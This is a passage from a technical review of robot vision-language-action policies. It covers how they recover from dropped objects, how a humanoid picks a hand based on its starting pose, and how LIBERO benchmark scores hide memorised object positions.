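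Li and colleagues kept the observer's weights fixed and computed its descriptions of all the demonstrations before training the policy. The demonstrations show successful runs, but each begins before the robot is holding the object. A description of a dropped object probably resembles those early ones, which would lead the policy to reach for the object again.

The benefit depends on the strength of the adjustment. On the drop tasks, success was 38.6% with $\alpha$ fixed at 0, about the same as plain pi-0, and 65.2% with a learned $\alpha$. Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 gave only 46.8%, so too strong an adjustment reduced the benefit. The size of the observer mattered much less. Using an observer with 72 billion parameters instead of 3 billion raised the benchmark average by only three points.

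The tests on the real arm used ten trials per condition. Without a disturbance, pi-0 put the cup in the box 8 times and ReViP 10 times. After a drop, pi-0 succeeded 4 times and ReViP 8 times. In a longer task, where the robot put a toy in a drawer, pi-0 recovered from a drop in 3 trials and ReViP in 7.

Li and colleagues attribute these gains to rebalancing vision and the state, but ReViP also gives the policy new information from a second, much more broadly trained model. That alone could help a policy with no bias towards the state. Repeating the early-closing test with ReViP would show more directly whether it follows the state less. On the swap tasks, pi-0-FAST, which has no observer, slightly outperformed ReViP.

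Newer policies may also need the remedy less. Without the observer, pi-0.5 succeeded in 54.4% of the drop trials, 17 points more than pi-0. With it, pi-0.5 succeeded in 68.2%. Part of the difference between the two policies may come from where the state enters the network. Pi-0 feeds it to the part that generates actions, while pi-0.5 feeds it to the language model as text. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) found that a state input worked best when fed to the language model, and suggests that feeding it straight to the action-generating part may weaken the influence of the images and the instruction. But pi-0.5 also had different pretraining, so this comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

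The observer slows control. On an NVIDIA H100 processor, each prediction took 44.6 milliseconds with pi-0 and 62.4 with ReViP, so the rate fell from about 22 predictions a second to 16. The observer runs once for each chunk of actions, in parallel with the policy, which keeps the delay small. Its description may therefore be slightly out of date when the policy uses it.

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, use a separate model to choose the robot's steps. After each step, the model checks whether it succeeded, identifies the cause of any failure, and decides whether the robot should repeat the step or go on. They trained the model on simulated failures, which they made by changing one thing in a successful run, such as the height of the gripper when it closes. When the model gave instructions to an unaltered pi-0.5, success on multi-step tasks rose by 5.4 points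 for kinds of task seen in training and 6.1 points for new kinds. They credit these gains to better division of the task into steps, so catching failures may account for only part of the improvement.

### Failures that nobody staged

An early-closing gripper and a forced drop are both artificial, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected failures that policies had caused themselves. They ran six policies on LIBERO's 130 tasks, used a vision-language model to find the moment in each video when the run went wrong, and saved the simulator's state at that point. People checked the results. The benchmark contains 2,178 of these situations, and a policy has to complete the original task from each one.

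In one of the recorded failures, the robot misses a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another, the instruction is to open a drawer, but the robot makes a placing movement near a plate. Liu and colleagues conclude that policies do not reliably check whether an action had its intended result. There is no count of how often each failure occurs. Nobody altered the inputs, so we cannot tell whether the state or a visual shortcut was responsible. The cause is also unclear when policies in another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, reach for an object after researchers have removed it.

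Liu and colleagues grouped the situations into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, where the robot only has to retry the same action, Pi-0 completed the task in 39% to 56% of attempts, depending on the suite. At the hardest level, where the robot first has to clear something out of the way, it succeeded in 0% to 8%. Two policies built on world models, which predict how a scene will change, did worse than Pi-0 at the easiest level, succeeding in 7% to 34% of attempts. According to the paper's list of inputs, these two policies receive no state, which would be further evidence that policies can fail to recover even when they don't rely on state. However, according to the description of their training, every policy received the state.

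The tests also include a condition much like the early-closing test, in which the robot starts with its gripper fully closed and may have to open it before doing anything else. Each situation is run five times this way and five times with the gripper open at the start. The main recovery rates combine the two conditions, so they do not show how much starting with a closed gripper reduces recovery.

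Some robots may carry on because they are not yet processing new images. A policy that predicts actions in chunks receives no new observation until the robot has carried out a set number of them. When Liu and colleagues raised that number from 4 to 32, recovery became less frequent in all four suites. At 20 actions a second, 32 actions take 1.6 seconds, long enough for an arm to move well away from a dropped object, whatever inputs its policy depends on.

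Demonstrations of recovery helped only a little. Liu and colleagues had four people steer the simulated robot out of 413 of the saved failures, then added the resulting 3,184 demonstrations to the ordinary training data. GR00T N1.5's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2% in situations that the new demonstrations did not include. Its success rate on the standard LIBERO tasks hardly changed, from 86.5% to 87.2%, even though about one run in seven had been failing and so gave it a chance to recover.

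## A humanoid that chose its hand by its starting pose

Jung and Park found that a policy controlling a two-armed robot could choose which hand to use based on the arms' starting position, and reach with the right hand for an apple on the left. They used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that had to grasp the apple, put it on a plate, let go and raise its arm. Their policies were versions of GR00T N1.5 fine-tuned on demonstrations. Every policy received joint readings and images from a high-mounted camera, and some also received images from two wrist cameras. The policies output absolute actions in the form of target joint positions.

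### One starting pose for each side

The first dataset had 306 demonstrations and two starting poses. The robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left, in the other when it was on the right, and in either when it was in the centre. The pose therefore indicated the correct hand as reliably as the apple's position did, and in early trials the policy tended to choose its hand based on the pose.

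A linear rule shows why the demonstrations allowed this. Let $x$ be the apple's side and $s$ the side that goes with the starting pose, with −1 for left and +1 for right. The rule chooses the right hand when $y$ is positive and the left hand when it is negative:

$$y=w_s\,s+w_x\,x$$

If we leave out the centre apples, $s=x$ in every demonstration, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With $w_s=0.8$ and $w_x=0.2$, the rule chooses the correct hand in all of these demonstrations. But if the robot starts in the right-hand pose and the apple is on the left, $y=0.8-0.2=0.6$, and the robot uses the wrong hand. *CIVIL* (2025) shows more generally that, for linear policies with correlated inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the demonstrations, and the differences between them cause no errors until the correlation breaks.

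Jung and Park then collected a second dataset that paired each of eight starting poses with both sides. They recorded 19 demonstrations for each pairing, or 304 in total, so the dataset was almost the same size as the first. For the linear rule, all four combinations of $s$ and $x$ are now equally common, and the mean squared error is

$$w_s^2+(w_x-1)^2$$

This is zero only when $w_s=0$ and $w_x=1$, so the data now penalise any use of the pose. But a neural network is more flexible than this rule, so it can choose the hand by the apple at the eight training poses and still choose by the arm's position at a new pose.

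### Scoring the preference for a hand

The policies don't output a choice of hand, so Jung and Park estimated hand preference from how much each side of the robot moved during the first 120 timesteps.

1. For each joint, they subtracted the current position from the target position to get the commanded movement.
2. They divided this by the joint's typical variation over all the policies' runs, so that joints with large movements would not dominate.
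3. They took the root mean square over the seven arm joints on each side, did the same for the seven hand joints, and added the two with a weight on the hand. Averaging over the 120 timesteps gave an activity $A_L$ for the left side and $A_R$ for the right.
4. They calculated the score

$$H=\frac{A_R-A_L}{A_R+A_L}$$

The score is −1 if only the left side moves and +1 if only the right side does. To separate a fixed preference from a response to the apple, they averaged the scores of all runs with the apple on the left, $\mu_\ell$, and of all runs with it on the right, $\mu_r$. They then calculated

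$$\text{residual bias}=\frac{\mu_\ell+\mu_r}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{responsiveness}=\frac{\mu_r-\mu_\ell}{2}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers for one policy at two starting poses:

| Starting pose | Apple | $A_L$ | $A_R$ | Score | Residual bias | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Left | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| First | Right | 0.6 | 1.4 | +0.4 | | |
| Second | Left | 0.8 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
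| Second | Right | 0.6 | 1.4 | +0.4 | | |

At the first starting pose, the side nearer the apple moves more. At the second, the right side moves more wherever the apple is, and the apple's position affects only the size of the difference.

The score measures the amount of movement but not its direction. An arm that moves a lot just to leave an awkward starting position counts the same as one that reaches for the apple. A score near zero can mean that both sides are moving or that neither is. The next experiment used a more direct measure, counting which hand the robot tried to use. Success rates would have been less informative, because a run counted as a success whichever hand the robot used.

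### Swapping an elbow and a wrist

The main experiment used the policy with wrist cameras, trained on the eight paired poses. At one test pose, called the biased pose, the policy had a residual bias of +0.25 and nearly always reached with the right hand for an apple on the left. At a second test pose, called the unbiased pose, the arms were in a broadly similar position, but the policy never did this.

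The biased and unbiased poses differed mainly in two joints of the right arm, by 1.27 and 1.39 radians (about 73 and 80 degrees). No other joint in that arm differed by more than 0.39 radians. According to the G1 joint order listed in *HuGe* (2026), the two joints are the elbow and the wrist pitch, which tilts the hand up and down. Jung and Park swapped these joints' values between the poses, started the robot in the resulting postures, and counted the attempts it made with its right hand when the apple was on the left. As a control, they swapped the values of two joints that differed less, the shoulder pitch and the wrist yaw.

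| Starting pose | Joints taken from the other pose | Right-hand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | 7 of 8 |
| Biased | Elbow | 3 of 10 |
| Biased | Elbow and wrist pitch | 0 of 4 |
| Biased | Shoulder pitch and wrist yaw (control) | 9 of 9 |
| Unbiased | None | 0 of 12 |
| Unbiased | Elbow and wrist pitch | 7 of 7 |
| Unbiased | Shoulder pitch and wrist yaw (control) | 0 of 12 |

Changing the starting positions of the same two joints removed the preference in one case and created it in the other, which is strong evidence that the starting posture caused it. The rates are imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for results from ten trials, is 53% to 98% for 7 of 8 and 0% to 49% for 0 of 4. But if the change had no effect, a split as extreme as 7 of 8 against 0 of 4 would occur by chance only about once in 100 times, and one as extreme as 0 of 12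 against 7 of 7 about once in 50,000.

The control shows that not every exchange of two joints changes the robot's choice. But it changed the posture much less, so it cannot show that the elbow and wrist pitch matter more than other joints. Turning the shoulder by 75 degrees might have had the same effect.

Jung and Park repeated the experiment with two policies trained on a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. The two-joint swap would have put the robot in an impossible posture, so they swapped four joints, two in each arm. The error this time was reaching with the left hand for an apple on the right. The swap reduced such attempts from 11 of 13 to 1 of 9 in the first policy and from 4 of 14 to 0 of 12 in the second, though the second change could be chance. The reverse swap had little effect. Attempts went from 2 of 7 to 4 of 10 in the first policy and stayed at zero in the second.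 The starting pose in which these left-hand errors occurred was one of the eight training poses, which the simulated demonstrations had paired equally with both sides. Equal pairing therefore did not guarantee an unbiased choice of hand, at least once other data had been mixed in.

### Which input carries the pose

Moving the elbow changes both the joint readings and the camera images. In *GR00T N1*, the joint readings enter the action-generating part through their own small network, while the images pass through a vision-language model. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) also passes images through a vision-language model. The swaps show that the pose caused the preference, but not whether it did so through the joint readings, the images, or both.

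To test the wrist cameras, Jung and Park blanked them at the biased pose. With the apple on the left, the policy tried the right hand in 97.1% of runs with both cameras working, 88.2% with the left one blanked and 40.5% with the right one blanked. Blanking both cameras reduced task success to 20%, but blanking either one alone hardly affected it, so the drop to 40.5% is unlikely to reflect a general breakdown. The right wrist camera apparently strengthened the preference for the right hand, but something else must account for the remaining right-hand attempts.

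Other comparisons also suggest that wrist images are not the only source of the bias. At the biased pose, a policy trained on the same simulated data without wrist cameras used the wrong hand in 6% of runs, compared with 33% for the policy with them. But another policy without wrist cameras, trained partly on real demonstrations of other tasks, used the wrong hand in 58% of runs.

Jung and Park found that blanking the cameras changed the target joint positions by a cosine distance of 0.002 to 0.008 and the movements they implied by 0.04 to 0.16. Cosine distance is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Absolute targets consist mostly of the robot's current position, which hides differences in what it does next. Suppose two joints are both at 1 radian, and one command moves the first joint by 0.1 while another moves the second by 0.1. The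 cosine distance is about 0.005 between the targets, (1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.1), and 1 between the movements.

A policy can depend on the starting pose even if it receives no joint readings. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the arm's initial pose in LIBERO tasks. Pi-0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and OpenVLA's fell from 76.5% to 4.1%, although OpenVLA has no state input. OpenVLA's failures must have come from the changed camera image or from the difficulty of starting in an unfamiliar place.

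A more direct test would give the policy the joint readings from one pose and the images from the other. Researchers did something similar in the raised-table experiment, where they shifted the state and left the images unchanged. The policy in that experiment output relative actions, so a false reading did not directly displace the arm. Jung and Park's policies output absolute targets, so a false elbow reading could make the arm jump by 70 degrees. Researchers could avoid the jump by comparing only the first predicted actions without executing them, although the mismatched inputs would still be out of distribution.

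### Pairing every pose with both sides

Training on the more varied dataset raised average task success across six test poses from 5.8% to 63.3% for the policy without wrist cameras and from 14.2% to 72.5% for the policy with them.

Breaking the link between pose and side probably explains only part of this. A policy that chose its hand from the pose alone, but was otherwise competent, would still succeed whenever the apple was on the matching side, so it should score far above 5.8%. The first policies must also have had trouble moving from unfamiliar postures. The second dataset had more poses and also paired each one with both sides. A dataset of eight poses, each tied to one side, would help separate the effects of these two changes.

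The policy without wrist cameras still succeeded in only 30% of runs from one pose. Jung and Park added demonstrations from two new poses, one on either side of that pose along the direction in which the starting poses varied most. Success there rose to 75%. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the gain of 45 points has a margin of error of about 28 points. Because they chose this pose for its low score, a second test might have given a somewhat higher score even without the new demonstrations.

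*mimic-one* (2025) recommends randomising the robot's starting pose and the position of every movable object in each demonstration to prevent such correlations.

Removing some demonstrations from an existing dataset can help. In a task from *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book out horizontally when nothing lay on top of it and vertically when another book did. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background, and the policy often pulled horizontally there even when this made the upper book fall. Filtering out half of the demonstrations, including those that contributed most to the failures, raised success from 44% to 84%.

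### When extra demonstrations made things worse

Jung and Park also added demonstrations from a real G1. These are the results without wrist cameras, averaged over 17 starting poses with 20 runs each:

| Data added to the simulated apple task | Share of simulated data | Success, all 17 poses | Success, 8 training poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 61.5% | 56.9% |
| Real apple task | 45% | 62.9% | 65.6% |
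| Seven real picking tasks | 9.4% | 40.3% | 45.6% |
| Thirteen real tasks | 4.6% | 32.6% | 40.0% |
| Seven real picking tasks, reweighted | 45.5% | 61.5% | 74.4% |

Much of the decline occurred because the extra tasks reduced the simulated task's share of training. When training sampled that task more often from the same data, the policy with seven extra tasks recovered to 61.5%.

Results at the biased pose differed from the averages. Adding the real apple task left overall success almost unchanged but reduced success at that pose from 85% to 30%. With the seven picking tasks, success at that pose stayed at 20% after reweighting. The robot hesitated less between its hands but used the wrong one in 58% of runs, up from 0%.

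Extra data did less harm when the policy had wrist cameras. The real apple demonstrations contained no wrist images, so Jung and Park filled those inputs with zeros. The resulting policy succeeded in 80.9% of runs, compared with 76.8% for the wrist-camera policy trained only on simulated data.

### Arm preferences in other models

All these results come from one task, one robot and one model family. Sensitivity to the starting pose varies widely among newer models. On the LIBERO-Plus starting-pose tests, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 96.2%, while a model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 60.8%, down from 96.8% on standard LIBERO. These tests use a single arm, so they do not measure a preference for one hand.

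Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Sight*, found that pi-0.5 sometimes used the wrong arm on a real two-armed robot. The policy completed the task with the specified arm in 62% of trials when the instruction specified the arm, and in 31% when the instruction specified both the arm and the object. Some of the failures could be failed grasps, and the researchers did not test whether the starting pose affected the choice of arm.

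Pretraining may be another source of arm preferences. *RoboSTD* (2026) examined 10,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data, and found that 64.3% of the hand events took place on the right side of the workspace. On ten simulated tasks, pretrained pi-0 succeeded in 75.9% of right-arm trials and 66.3% of left-arm trials, while ACT, which was not pretrained, succeeded in 50.4% and 50.0%. The two policies also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. A general preference for the right also could not explain the left-hand errors that Jung and Park observed.

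*RoboSTD* reduced the imbalance by mirroring demonstrations, which means reflecting the images, joint readings and actions so that a right-arm recording becomes a left-arm one. On the three tasks with the largest gaps, pi-0's left-arm success rose from 57.0% to 72.0%, while its right-arm success stayed at about 85%. The policy with mirrored data also had an extra stage of training, which may account for part of the gain.

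## Moved and missing objects: what high benchmark scores concealed

Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of trials on LIBERO's standard tasks. But the test scenes barely differ from the training scenes, so a policy that reaches for memorized locations could also score well. In 2025, two research groups altered LIBERO's scenes to test how well the policies would still perform.

### How little the standard tests vary

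LIBERO supplies 50 fixed starting scenes for testing each task. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, measured how much an object's position varies across them. Their measure, the placement radius, is the radius of the smallest disc that contains all the test positions of object $o$ in task $t$:

$$R_t(o)=\min_{c}\;\max_{s}\;\lVert x_t^o(s)-c\rVert$$

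Here $x_t^o(s)$ is the object's position on the table in scene $s$, and $c$ is the centre of the disc. If the radius is 1 cm, a robot that always reaches for $c$ is never more than 1 cm from the object. These are the radii for the object that distinguishes each task from the others in its suite:

| Suite | Average radius | Range over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 0.30 cm | 0.00–1.17 cm |
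| LIBERO-Goal | 1.48 cm | 0.00–2.48 cm |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 2.15 cm | 1.49–4.49 cm |
| LIBERO-Long | 3.10 cm | 2.85–3.28 cm |

LIBERO-Object varies less than its designers specified. Its task files specify that the target can appear anywhere in a square 5 cm wide, but the supplied positions span at most 1.9 cm. In six of the ten tasks, the target is at the same point in all 50 scenes. Across the ten tasks, the targets occupy only two places on the table, 22.1 cm apart.

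Allada and colleagues tested whether this matters by building a controller that receives no image and no instruction. It looks up the average test positions of the target and the basket for the current task, then runs a fixed pick-and-place routine. On one task, picking up a can of alphabet soup, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, but in only 10 of 30 when the researchers spread the can's positions over the full 5 cm square. The new scenes were not harder to handle, since the same routine succeeded in all 30 when given the true positions.

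A robot can therefore score well on that task without perceiving anything, but this does not show that any trained policy does so. The experiment's only trained component, a small network that predicts where to reach, fell from 19 to 13 successes out of 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Moving, replacing and removing objects

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues altered a task in which the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they moved the bottle, the gripper still went towards the bottle's usual position, and when they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air there. The robot also made nearly the same movement as before when they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd".

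These examples are given without counts, and some reveal more than others. The demonstrations don't cover missing objects or gibberish instructions, so those tests have no correct behaviour to compare with. Moving the bottle is a fairer test because the robot can still complete the task.

The benchmark makes one kind of change at a time, with 50 trials per task. In the position test, the target trades places with another object, so the remembered movement leads to the wrong one. The table shows success rates averaged over the four suites.

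| Policy | New appearance | Positions swapped | Instruction reworded | Task changed | Different table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 68% |
| pi-0 | 91% | 0% | 91% | 0% | 39% |
| pi-0.5 | 96% | 21% | 96% | 1% | 53% |

The policies do well on tests with new colours or wording, where the remembered movement is still correct, but almost always fail when positions are swapped or the task changes, which makes that movement wrong. *Grounded Action Model* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate comparison and concludes that success depends on whether the memorised path is still valid. OpenVLA's overall average of 52% on LIBERO-PRO hides the fact that it solved none of the position or task tests.

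The zeros for changed tasks are less reliable than those for swapped positions. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. With the usual test programs, the policy therefore receives the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal. The paper cites an independent rerun in which pi-0.5 succeeded in 4% of changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. Nobody has established which instruction the published scores used. The same fault would make the reworded-instruction test identical to the standard one. It does not affect the position test, because swapping objects does not change the correct instruction.

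Some recent models have the same weakness. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* introduced PatchWAM in September 2026. The model succeeded in 98.4% of unaltered trials, but in only 8.8% of those with changed positions and 5.0% of those with changed tasks.

### The distance at which policies fail

Zhou and colleagues also moved the target object in LIBERO-Object by increasing distances. Success rates fell to zero beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and pi-0, and beyond about 0.4 units for pi-0.5. Singh and Kanjilal found from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so these limits are about 14 and 28 cm.

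They then measured pi-0.5 again, alongside their own policy, RageVLA, which receives a list of the objects in the scene with their estimated positions. They trained RageVLA on 132,610 simulated demonstrations in which almost every object and piece of furniture had moved. At the largest distances, the benchmark sometimes puts the target out of the arm's reach or the basket off the table. The success rates below leave out those impossible trials, which were half of the trials at 35 cm.

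| Distance moved | pi-0.5, along x | pi-0.5, along y | RageVLA, along x | RageVLA, along y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% | 88% | 94% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% | 91% | 84% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 8% | 87% | 55% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 83% | 52% |

At least over short distances, pi-0.5 must have adjusted its movement to the object's new position. When Allada and colleagues displaced the grasping point of their lookup controller by 4 cm, it failed in every trial on both tasks they tried. A policy that always reached for one remembered point should fail at a similar distance, but pi-0.5 succeeded in more than nine trials out of ten at 7 cm. The comparison is rough because the two systems grasp differently.

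A policy can look at the object and still fail when it moves far, because it has learned to adjust only within a limited range. Suppose the object usually stands at $c$ and now stands at $x$. A policy with a remembered place sends the hand to $c$. A policy that interpolates sends the hand to $x$ as long as the shift is no more than $r$, and stops at a distance $r$ from $c$ if the shift is larger. If the gripper can tolerate an error of $g$, the policies succeed under these conditions:

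$$\text{Remembered place: } |x-c|\le g \qquad\qquad \text{Interpolation: } |x-c|\le r+g$$

With $g=3$ cm and $r=15$ cm, both policies fail when the object is shifted 28 cm, but the hand stops 28 cm from the object under the policy with the remembered place and 13 cm from it under the other. At a shift of 10 cm, only the policy with the remembered place fails. Testing at several distances or recording where the hand stops can therefore distinguish the two policies, but a success rate at one large distance cannot. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy "does not perform online spatial reasoning or object localization", which is too strong a claim for pi-0.5.

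### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, contains 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's tasks. It covers the layout of objects, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. These are the success rates from the researchers' main analysis for standard scenes and three of the seven changes:

| Policy | Standard | Layout | Robot start | Viewpoint |
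|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% |
| pi-0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 63.9% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 50.3% | 4.3% |

Most policies lost far more from a new starting pose than from a new layout. Pi-0, for example, lost 88 points from a new pose and 24 from a new layout. The smaller loss seems to contradict LIBERO-PRO, where pi-0 never succeeded once objects had swapped places.

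The definition of a layout change probably explains this. Some of the altered layouts only add irrelevant objects, which hardly affected pi-0. Others move or turn the target, which reduced success much more. Even in these, Fei and colleagues kept the relations that the instruction mentions, so a bowl "next to the cookie box" stayed next to it. A score of 70% therefore combines an easy test with a moderately hard one, and neither puts another object where the target used to be.

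The drops for new starting poses are also hard to interpret. Nora lost 47 points even though, like OpenVLA, it relies only on an outside camera, so the state input cannot be the only cause. Pi-0's low score may also depend on the version tested. *ΔWAM* lists a rerun of pi-0 that scored 40.8% with new starting poses and 61.0% with new viewpoints, compared with 6.0% and 13.8% in the benchmark's final results.

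More varied training data helped with some changes much more than with others. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new viewpoints, from 68.7% to 77.6% with new layouts, and from 21.7% to only 30.3% with new starting poses. The same automated process generated the training and test scenes, so the gains apply to kinds of change the model had seen in training.

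Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each, and the policy consistently did worse than it would have if the changes acted independently. If one change leaves 80% of a policy's successes intact and another leaves 60%, for example, independent effects would leave 48% when both are made. In a real kitchen or workshop, moving a robot to a new table usually changes several of these conditions at once.

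### What a reach for the old place can show

A hand that travels smoothly to an object's old place is probably following a remembered position, like rule B in the earlier one-dimensional example. But the test does not show which input tells the hand that it has arrived. Rule B needs only the hand's position, which a policy could get from several sources:

- **The state input**, as on the raised table.
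- **The arm against the background.** An outside camera shows the arm in front of a familiar scene, so a policy can steer the hand to a remembered part of the picture. This could explain why OpenVLA failed every position test without a state input.
- **The geometry of the camera.** A policy can learn which hand movement goes with each location in the image, but that rule holds only for one camera position.
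- **Elapsed time.** A policy can carry out a long chunk of actions without new input, or use its history to recognise how far a familiar movement has progressed.

Further tests would give different results depending on which source the policy relies on. For each source, the table shows whether the hand would stop in a different place if the policy relied on that source alone.

| Source of the hand's position | State reading shifted | Outside camera moved | Arm held still at the start |
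|---|---|---|---|
| State input | Yes | No | No |
| Outside image | No | Yes | No |
| Elapsed time | No | No | Yes |

Real policies probably mix these sources, and each test adds an unfamiliar input that can itself cause failures. However, the relocation test gives the same result for all three sources.

Moving the camera can cause failures even in a policy that is given the object's location. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave their policy a map of the target's exact location in each image, taken from the simulator, so it did not need to remember where the object was. The policy succeeded in 88.6% of standard LIBERO trials, 67.3% with new layouts, and only 9.8% with new viewpoints. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that it had learned to convert image locations into hand movements in a way that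 works only for the training camera.

Evidence on how background changes affect performance is inconsistent. After the table changed, OpenVLA succeeded in 85% to 98% of trials in three of LIBERO-PRO's suites, but in none of the trials in the fourth. In LIBERO-Plus, new background textures reduced its success rate from 76.5% to 25.3%. Singh and Kanjilal note that LIBERO-PRO never released the files for the changed table, so other researchers cannot repeat that test exactly.

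Singh and Kanjilal identified the input that guided their own policy, RageVLA. They gave each object in RageVLA's list of object positions the position of another object and left the camera images unchanged. RageVLA followed the false positions, and its success rate in LIBERO-Object's original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy replaying memorised movements would have been unaffected, since every object was in its usual place.

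When they also removed the list altogether, success in the original layouts stayed at 96.5%. That test alone would not have revealed the policy's reliance on the list. The policy could manage without the list because its other inputs also located the target, but it followed the list when the list was present and wrong. Training had hidden each kind of input at random, so a missing list was familiar to the policy. After objects swapped places, success fell from 96.5% to 69% when the list was removed.

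### Randomising every position

If fixed positions allow the shortcut, training with random positions should remove it. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested this in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* with a simulated arm, five household objects and instructions to grasp one of them. The demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents that knew the exact positions. The researchers trained SmolVLA, a VLA with 0.45 billion parameters, separately on four ranges of positions, and pi-0.5 on the two widest. The figures below are percentages of 100 trials.

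| Policy | Where each object could stand | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Its own 4 × 6 cm region | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Its own 8 × 12 cm region | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | Its own 12 × 16 cm region | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere in 35 × 50 cm | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| pi-0.5 | Its own 12 × 16 cm region | 10 | 11 | 60 |
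| pi-0.5 | Anywhere in 35 × 50 cm | 6 | 15 | 16 |

SmolVLA scored well when each object had its own small region, much as in LIBERO, but almost never succeeded when objects could be placed anywhere. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that SmolVLA chose its target mainly by region.

But SmolVLA must have used its cameras to find the object within the right region, because its hand ended within 5 cm of the object every time. A hand that always went to the centre of a 12 by 16 cm region would end that close about 41% of the time, if object positions were spread evenly over the region.

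A second experiment shows how limited this use of vision was. Each object appeared in three of five small regions during training, and the researchers tested it in the other two. In familiar combinations of object and region, the hand ended near the right object in 100% of trials and grasped it in 44%. In new combinations, the figures were 2% and 0%, although the policy had seen every object and every region. The policy could not have scored 100% in familiar combinations by memorizing one place per object, because it had to find out which of three regions held the object. It had learned to use vision for this, but only among the regions where that object had appeared in training.

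When objects could be anywhere, going from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations changed SmolVLA's success rate from 2% to 1% and pi-0.5's from 4% to 6%. Emukpere and colleagues take this as evidence that more data alone does not teach a policy to connect the instruction to the right object.

The limited training weakens that conclusion. Each demonstration lasts 2.5 seconds at 20 timesteps a second, so 100,000 demonstrations contain 5 million timesteps. The default training, 30,000 updates on 128 examples each, processes 3.84 million. Training therefore covered less than one full pass through the largest dataset, but nearly eight through the smaller one. For pi-0.5, the researchers also kept the vision-language model fixed and trained only the part that generates actions. The experiment shows that adding data without adding training did not help.

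SmolVLA was also poor at finding and grasping a single object that could be placed anywhere. It grasped the object in only 15% of trials and ended near it in 38%. Adding a second object reduced these figures to 2% and 4%, so having to choose the right object made the task much harder.

RageVLA shows that learning from widely varied positions is possible. It was trained with 23 passes through 2.79 million examples, about 17 times as many as in Emukpere and colleagues' default training, and succeeded in 94% of LIBERO-PRO's trials with swapped positions in LIBERO-Object. In the other three suites, where the tasks are more complicated, it succeeded in 36% to 53% of such trials. Unlike ordinary VLAs, it also received a list of object positions from a separate network trained on exact labels from the simulator. Singh and Kanjilal did not test the varied data and the object list separately, so the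 relative importance of the two is unknown.

### Scores in late 2026

Robustness to new starting poses has improved a great deal since the first LIBERO-Plus results, but no single model does best on every change. *ΔWAM* compares its own model, which learns to predict future video along with actions, with several others:

| Model | Standard | Robot start | Viewpoint | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
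| pi-0.5 | 96.9% | 77.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 89.7% | 23.4% | 71.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 82.2% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 96.2% | 60.9% | 58.4% |

ΔWAM has almost the same success rate with new starting poses as in standard scenes, yet it does worse than the other three with new layouts. Pi-0 had the opposite pattern in the first tests. Its developers attribute ΔWAM's weakness to large changes in viewpoint and arrangement, which put the scene outside the range of small variations that their training method covers. (The paper also gives an overall score of 87.8%, which is higher than its scores for the seven kinds of change allow.)

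Other models' scores are more even. *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8% across all 10,030 altered tasks, with 83.7% for new starting poses and 84.4% for new viewpoints. The model in *Beyond Which* (2026) scores 98.9% on standard LIBERO and 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus, but 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO. RageVLA's larger version scores 73% on LIBERO-PRO, though its success rate on the standard tasks is slightly lower, at 96%.

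*RoboSeed*'s model scored 65.7% with new viewpoints and 94.9% with new lighting. The paper points out that the categories differ in difficulty, so such a gap does not establish a cause. A viewpoint test that moves the camera to twice its usual distance may be a bigger change than a new light.

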